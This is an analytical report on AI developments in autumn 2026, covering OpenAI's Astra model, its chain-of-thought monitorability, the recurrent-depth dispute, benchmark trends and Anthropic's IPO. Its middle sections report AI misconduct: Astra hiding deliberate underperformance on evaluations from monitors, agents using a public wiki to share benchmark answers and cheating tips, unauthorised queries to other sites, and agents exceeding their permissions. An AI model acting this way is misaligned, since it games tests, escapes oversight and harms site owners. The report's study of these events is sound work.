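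OpenAI compared monitors that saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or both. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from reasoning alone, and generally also from reasoning and actions together, but easier to monitor from actions alone. Most of the added difficulty came from Astra's shorter reasoning. When the two models' reasoning was about equally long, the gap shrank in most tests, although it remained in a few.

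In the launch post, OpenAI said that Astra's monitorability fell in tests that explicitly asked it to evade monitoring. The system card shows that monitorability also fell without that instruction, so the problem was broader than the launch post suggested.

OpenAI attributed the decline to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. It was somewhat reassured that Astra still seemed unable to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. Monitors that saw both reasoning and actions also caught nearly every sabotage attempt in several tests. But OpenAI found that Astra could follow an instruction to underperform on an evaluation without being detected. This is a serious weakness because developers use evaluations to decide how dangerous a model is.

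The UK institute measured how much Astra could do without written reasoning. It estimated Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics, at 50% reliability, as 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head," according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). He called this "extremely concerning."

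Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters at the launch that the company would have to strengthen its monitoring, Axios reported. He said it could extend chain-of-thought monitoring, add monitors that read the model's internal activity (activation monitoring), or get models to write down more of their reasoning.

Three days later, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training works, and said the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing." He added a third cause to the two OpenAI had already given, which was that models mix private reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly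 keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

In *Astra is hard to monitor*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this combination alarming because OpenAI was relying on a method that it expected to get weaker and had no promising replacement. OpenAI said it would not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment. It didn't specify the limit, so outsiders can't hold the company to it.

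### The report about recurrent depth

Many researchers were worried before they could read any of these results. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) was online by 2 September, the day before the launch. Its source said Astra used recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model process the same text several times internally before it writes anything. Less of such a model's thinking would be visible, although the source didn't think this was necessarily a significant problem with Astra.

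An ordinary language model passes its data through many layers of calculation once to produce each token, then uses that token as part of the input for the next. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes the data through some of its layers repeatedly before producing each token. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that looped models in some studies matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. This gives developers a strong commercial reason to use them.

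For a hypothetical model with 100 layers that runs 20 of them six times, the number of layers the data passes through for each token is:

80 + (20 × 6) = 200

The model does twice as much sequential work as an ordinary 100-layer model before it writes a word, and an overseer who reads the chain of thought sees none of that work. If a company raised the number of loops far enough, the model might do nearly all its reasoning in what researchers call "neuralese," strings of numbers that people can't read.

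Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said he was "extremely concerned" and warned that OpenAI could later increase the looping enough to destroy chain-of-thought monitoring. He did not claim to know that Astra itself was much harder to monitor, according to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*.

Greenblatt wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date." He too thought the looping in Astra was probably limited, and worried most about where it could lead. He had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents' written reasoning was essential for working out what had happened. He argued that the investigation would have been much harder if the agents had reasoned internally.

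Last Week in AI reported that Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of "playing with fire, risking a taboo" that it and Anthropic had fought to establish. The dispute divided people who had once agreed. TNW (2026) noted that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper on monitorability with researchers from Redwood, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Pachocki answered on 2 September that he wanted to prevent a race towards unmonitorable models "kicked off by confused reporting." He didn't deny that Astra used the technique, but said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI denied that it was moving towards neuralese and said Astra's reasoning remained legible.

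His figure calmed some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "very bad if true," then welcomed the clarification as "great news" because the change was smaller than he had assumed. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wasn't too worried about twice GPT-4's depth, but he feared a slippery slope towards many more loops. They were right to soften their views, since a factor of two doesn't put Astra in a new category. A company could get the same depth by building an ordinary model with twice as many layers.

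The fear that OpenAI will set a precedent is harder to answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Last Week in AI cited reporting that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already discussing similar techniques.

Researchers also disagreed about whether recurrent depth had caused Astra's decline in monitorability. OpenAI was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain the model's greater control over its reasoning. Mowshowitz doubted this because the decline was much larger than earlier trends would suggest. He estimated that Astra's general ability would account for a time horizon of five to nine minutes without written reasoning, not 30. His estimate is rough, and possible contamination of the maths test could explain some of the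 gap. He also pointed out that OpenAI's own explanation is more worrying. A company can drop a bad design, but every developer will face the same problem if monitorability falls because models become more capable.

### The agents on the German wiki

On 4 September, the day after the launch, four independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had used a public wiki as a message board. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) names the researchers as Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Larsen. DseWiki is a nearly dormant German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents were working on a web research benchmark and used the wiki to share answers and tips for cheating.

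Last Week in AI lists the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | The agents make their first successful edit |
| 16 June | Activity surges to about 13,000 edits over a week |
| 19 June | The site's administrator starts deleting the agents' pages |
| 21 June | A computer at an OpenAI address visits the wiki |
| 22 June | The agents stop editing |
| 2 July | The agents make a final burst of edits, and OpenAI visits again six hours later |
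| 4 September | The researchers publish, and OpenAI says it is reviewing their findings |
| 5 September | OpenAI confirms the incident |

*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that these agents had permission to use the web, unlike those that attacked Hugging Face. Their misconduct was in what they did on the web, so Last Week in AI wasn't quite right to say that they had escaped containment.

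In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI said it had treated misalignment as "largely a research question." It acknowledged that real-world effects now required it to disclose more, and promised a framework for reporting such incidents within weeks. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say when it had learned of the episode. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

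If OpenAI's staff understood what they were seeing on 21 June, the company stayed silent for almost 11 weeks. OpenAI was right that the industry had no common standard for disclosing incidents like this. But this was no longer only a research question, because OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to someone else's website, and the administrator needed five weeks after the last burst of edits to clean up.

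The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but wouldn't say when the report arrived. EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst ones within two days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events. He wanted lawmakers to extend those laws instead of relying on OpenAI's voluntary framework.

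Researchers soon found traces of the agents on at least 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. The agents had also made unauthorised queries to an FBI site that publishes crime statistics, but the researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database.

The episode is stronger evidence about OpenAI's openness than about Astra's behaviour. OpenAI tested Astra for a similar fault, using a simulated message board that contained instructions to act improperly. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of samples and never followed the instructions.

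### Later evidence about Astra's design and conduct

Pachocki had promised more detail about Astra's architecture, but his essay of 6 September doesn't discuss recurrent depth. A comparison with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI added to the system card on 22 September, gives some indirect evidence. In reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought 60.9% of the time, compared with 23.2% for GPT-6 Sol and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits OpenAI's view that control over reasoning grows with capability, but GPT-6 Sol and Astra may also differ in architecture, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause of the difference.

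OpenAI repeated the planted-flag test in September with slight changes. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the planted flag in 59.6% of cases, and Astra again never did. The result has held up, at least in OpenAI's own tests.

On 29 September OpenAI published results for "dots," always-on agents that run on Astra and handle a stream of jobs over long periods. OpenAI gave the agents a series of related tasks and changed their permissions between tasks, often without telling them. It found no severe breaches, but the agents sometimes exceeded their permissions in moderate ways, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one. This happened in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of samples with ten.

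## The debate over whether the week was a watershed

Anthropic and OpenAI released their best models two days apart, and OpenAI's president talked of an AGI era, so many people called the week a turning point, though they didn't all mean the same thing. A week can be a watershed because a model does much better than past progress would predict, because one company takes a lasting lead, or because people start giving AI work they used to do themselves. There is reasonable evidence that September 2026 brought a jump in ability, almost none that it brought a lasting change in who leads, and little evidence about whether people handed more of their work to AI.

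### The case for a turning point

Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, published one of the warmest reactions just after the launch. He wrote that Astra's one big problem was that it was "too good." He thought it had beaten Fable 5.1 across the benchmarks and nearly exhausted tests that people still treated as meaningful frontiers. Romero had not yet used the model and was relying on OpenAI's launch post and early testers. The launch post supports a weaker comparison with Fable 5.1, because it gives no score for that model on many of the tests.

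Only part of Romero's essay supports the idea of a watershed. He described a leap in ability, arguing that models now do so well on tests that "the only benchmark left is reality." But he didn't expect Astra to change the world any time soon. "The world moves at the speed of meat," he wrote, meaning that people need years to learn how to use what a model can already do.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI gave the debate its most quoted line: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." OpenAI chose it to promote the model, publishing it as a testimonial in its launch post. Burnham doesn't name the era in the quotation, but he was probably talking about mathematics, which makes his claim narrower and easier to defend. Epoch runs the FrontierMath test, which Astra had almost completed, and OpenAI placed the quotation above the section on science, next to two new results about prime numbers. One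 concerns primes that lie close together. In the other, Astra improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, changing a term that had stood for more than 80 years.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance" in the same post. According to Latent Space's launch-day roundup, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 had gone from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months, about twice as fast as his colleague François Chollet had expected. Both men were judging by one set of puzzle games, and the near-perfect score needed a harness that preserved the model's reasoning.

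Two companies' tests are better evidence than the testimonials. The search company Perplexity found that Astra scored 13.5% higher than Fable 5.1 on WANDR, its research benchmark, at 6.1% lower cost. Vals AI found that Astra scored 68% on a code migration test, ten points ahead of the next model, and was two to four times as fast.

The most direct claim about a change in how models are used came from Latent Space, which described Astra as "one of a new class of models" able to do the whole job of an AI engineer. Its testers had tried Astra on their own practical tasks, which gives the claim more weight than a reaction to a demo. But they were expert users with an unusually large budget, and the word "class" suggests that Astra was not the only such model.

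Some people also pointed to the attention Astra received. About nine hours after the launch, its announcement had 36 million views and 164,000 likes. Latent Space noted that OpenAI had beaten Anthropic in launch popularity for the first time. But popularity on social media isn't evidence of the model's quality, since most of the people who liked the post couldn't yet use it.

### The case against

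Sceptics relied heavily on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which on launch day put Astra level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind Fable 5.1. Later results weakened this objection. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra seven points above Sol in coding, at about 15% higher cost per task. By the end of the month, its figures also implied a six-point lead over Sol on the revised Intelligence Index. The launch-day tie was largely due to the tests the index included at the time.

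A better objection to calling the week a watershed is that the competition was close. On MirrorCode, one of the coding tests that Epoch AI reports, Astra scored 46.7%, which put it between Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, and Claude Fable 5, released in June. A model that began a new era should not trail a competitor's three-month-old model at programming, the work that developers most often pay for. Latent Space found a middle position most credible: a big jump, but with messy benchmark results.

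Any case for calling the week a watershed depends almost entirely on Astra. Fable 5.1, the week's other flagship, was a strong model, but nobody prominent seems to have argued that it began an era. Stratechery wrote in its weekly overview that the most interesting part of the Fable 5.1 announcement was the terms, because Anthropic was retreating from data retention policies that had angered customers.

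People in AI also often call weeks historic. Commentators had already used the phrase "AI's watershed week" in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. In hindsight, GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend. It scored 150.0, and Epoch AI's trend line passes through 150.1 on its release date. A false alarm in 2025 doesn't prove that there was another in 2026, but it is a good reason to check the trend before accepting the claim.

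### Whether Astra broke the trend

Epoch fitted a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that had each set a record on its Capabilities Index at release, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It used data from 1 September, before it had scored Astra, so the line can serve as a forecast to check Astra's score against.

For 3 September the line predicts a record of 165.3. The 90% prediction interval, the range that should contain the next record-setting model nine times in ten, runs from 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch gave Astra 169 at launch and 166 on 16 September. Since the line rises by 14 points a year, the launch score puts Astra about 14 weeks ahead of schedule:

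(169 − 165.3) ÷ 14 × 52 ≈ 14

With the later score, Astra was less than three weeks ahead.

Both scores fall inside the interval, and Epoch noted on launch day that 169 was within the trend's range of uncertainty. So the index did not detect a break. But a break would have been hard to detect, because a single model has to score about 5.5 points above the trend line, equal to nearly five months of progress, to fall outside the interval.

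Of the 13 earlier models, o1 was the furthest above the line, by about 1.7 points in December 2024. If Astra's score is 166, it was an ordinary record, only 0.7 points above the line and less than o1, o3 or GPT-5.5 Pro had been. If the score is 169, Astra was 3.7 points above, more than twice as far as o1. The comparison slightly favors Astra, because Epoch fitted the line to the earlier models and they naturally lie close to it, but a score of 169 would still make Astra the largest positive surprise since reasoning models appeared.

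Epoch has since returned Astra's score to 169, which supports the larger estimate of the surprise. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 4 November change to the index's statistical method, so scores published after that date may not be directly comparable with a line fitted in September.

A slow summer also made the jump feel larger than it was. Fable 5 had raised the record by less than a point in June, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 beat it in July. By 1 September the record was 2.7 points below the trend line. Part of Astra's gain therefore only brought the record back to the trend, but users compared Astra with the models they had been using all summer.

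November is a stronger candidate for a break. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, about six points above the same line and at the top of the prediction interval. The change of method makes that comparison uncertain too. Even so, if Astra's score made September a watershed, Fable 5.2's larger departure from the line would make November a bigger one.

### Who led from late September to November

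The Next Web reported in launch week that OpenAI said it had overtaken Anthropic. Astra drew level with Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index within days, but did not stay level for long.

Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) shows that Astra faced competition from both Anthropic and OpenAI itself. By 28 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and its cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 56, against Astra's 53. A day later, 26 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came within a point of Astra at $0.72 per task instead of $3.26. At its extra-high effort setting, it beat Astra by a point in coding for less than 15% of the cost.

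| Date | Leader of the Intelligence Index | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's best Sol model | Sol's cost per task, as a share of Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 53 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 52 | 22% |
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 57 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 55 | 20% |
| 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 57 | GPT-6.2 Sol, 57 | About 15% |

Astra's score rose four points in October because Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced several tests, not because the model had improved. The September scores therefore can't be compared with the later ones. The new version dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which Astra had done badly, and added Terminal-Bench-Science, on which it led with 63%. These changes probably explain much of why Opus 5.5's lead shrank from five points to one.

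Astra was still second almost eight weeks after its release, and it cost $6.24 per task, compared with $10.04 for Opus 5.5. That is a good record in this market. But leadership had become hard to define, because five companies each had a model that came first on at least one of the nine tests. Opus 5.5 won three and Astra two, while another Anthropic model and models from Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot won one each.

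Both September flagships got successors in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with the new Astra five points above the original. The new Astra cost 20% less per token but was no better than the old one on the Coding Agent Index. GPT-6.2 Sol matched September's Astra on the Intelligence Index for about 15% of the cost. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and had also passed Opus 5.5, so the two-company race of early September had ended.

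OpenAI does better on Epoch's index, where Astra held the record from 3 September until Fable 5.2 arrived on 9 November, a little over nine weeks. In the two years before Astra, a record lasted about seven and a half weeks on average, so Astra's run was longer than usual but not remarkable.

OpenAI made ten of the 13 record-setting models on the same list, Google two and Anthropic one. By that measure, Anthropic's lead over the summer was new, and Astra returned OpenAI to its usual lead. On the Artificial Analysis index, by contrast, Anthropic was ahead before Astra, briefly level with it and ahead again by the end of the month. Neither index shows that the week began a lasting change in which company led.

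### Anthropic's share offering

Romero also thought readers of OpenAI's launch post would conclude that Astra had dealt "a serious blow to Anthropic's IPO narrative," possibly scaring shareholders away. An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The argument was plausible, because investors who saw Anthropic lose its lead two days after a launch might well ask how long any of its models could stay ahead, and so how much customers would keep paying for them.

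Investors answered in November:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 November | Anthropic offers 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each |
| 18 November | Anthropic sets the price at $83 and sells 980 million shares |
| 19 November | The shares close at just over $97 on their first day of trading |

Whatever effect Astra had on how Anthropic was perceived, it did not deter investors from the company's IPO. Anthropic (2026) published the original terms, and Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported the higher price, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record that beat the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares rose 17% on their first day, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows, as Stan (2026)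 noted in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

A milder version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Astra might have made Anthropic worth less than it would otherwise have been, even though the sale went well. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reported that the initial range fell well short of the $2 trillion some people had floated weeks earlier. Even the first-day closing price implies a value below that:

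$1.5 trillion × 97 ÷ 83 ≈ $1.75 trillion

The timing is evidence against Astra having caused the lower range. Astra had probably been out for a month or more when people were still floating $2 trillion, only weeks before 10 November. A sell-off in AI shares is a simpler explanation.

Some investors did share the worry behind Romero's argument. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was too high given the unknowns about "moats," the advantages that protect a company from competitors. Astra is a fair example of why an investor might worry about moats, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are too, so the concern can be explained without treating the week as a watershed.

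The sale is also an imperfect test, because Anthropic had regained the lead by then. It released Fable 5.2 the day before it began marketing the shares. Investors never had to decide what Anthropic would be worth if Astra had stayed ahead. Anthropic's quick recovery is also evidence against a lasting change.

### Whether people used AI differently

A change in how people use AI would matter most to those outside the industry, but it is the hardest kind of change to assign to a particular week. Early reviews suggest that Astra made computer use practical for some jobs that people had still been doing themselves. The reviews don't show how many people changed their habits, or whether the changes lasted after the first week of trying the model.

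Romero's test was whether Astra would raise the world's GDP by 10% that year, or even 5%, though he admitted that such goals were excessive. Nobody could expect a model to do that within four months, and a technology can change work profoundly long before it raises GDP by that much. He is right, though, that if organisations take years to adapt, a single release week is unlikely to bring a sharp change in what people do.

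The available figures mostly show changes that were already under way. Epoch AI found that in April, 4% of mathematics preprints (papers posted before formal publication) acknowledged using AI. By August, before Astra's release, the share was 25%, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

In October Epoch also reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside developers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. This is a dramatic change in how one group works, but it is a poor guide to everyone else because OpenAI's staff don't face a customer's bill or usage limits. The measure can also rise without any extra work, because Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

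Late September may have mattered more for ordinary use than the launch, partly because of price. GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched Astra's measured ability at a fifth of the price, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Many tasks that were possible but too expensive with Astra would have become worth automating with Sol, especially those a company needed to run thousands of times.

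The mathematical results of October and November are a much stronger candidate than the first week of September for the moment in 2026 when AI did something it plainly could not do before. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation by its AI of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. The same day it released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is well defined in four dimensions, which settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. Astra's September results on prime numbers were real advances, but they improved known bounds, while the autumn's proofs settled questions that had defined whole fields. The validity of a proof also doesn't depend on the choice of harness or the weights of an index. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because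 a computer can check the answer, so these results don't show that other professions have reached the same point. The preprint figures also suggest that mathematicians had begun to change how they worked by the summer.
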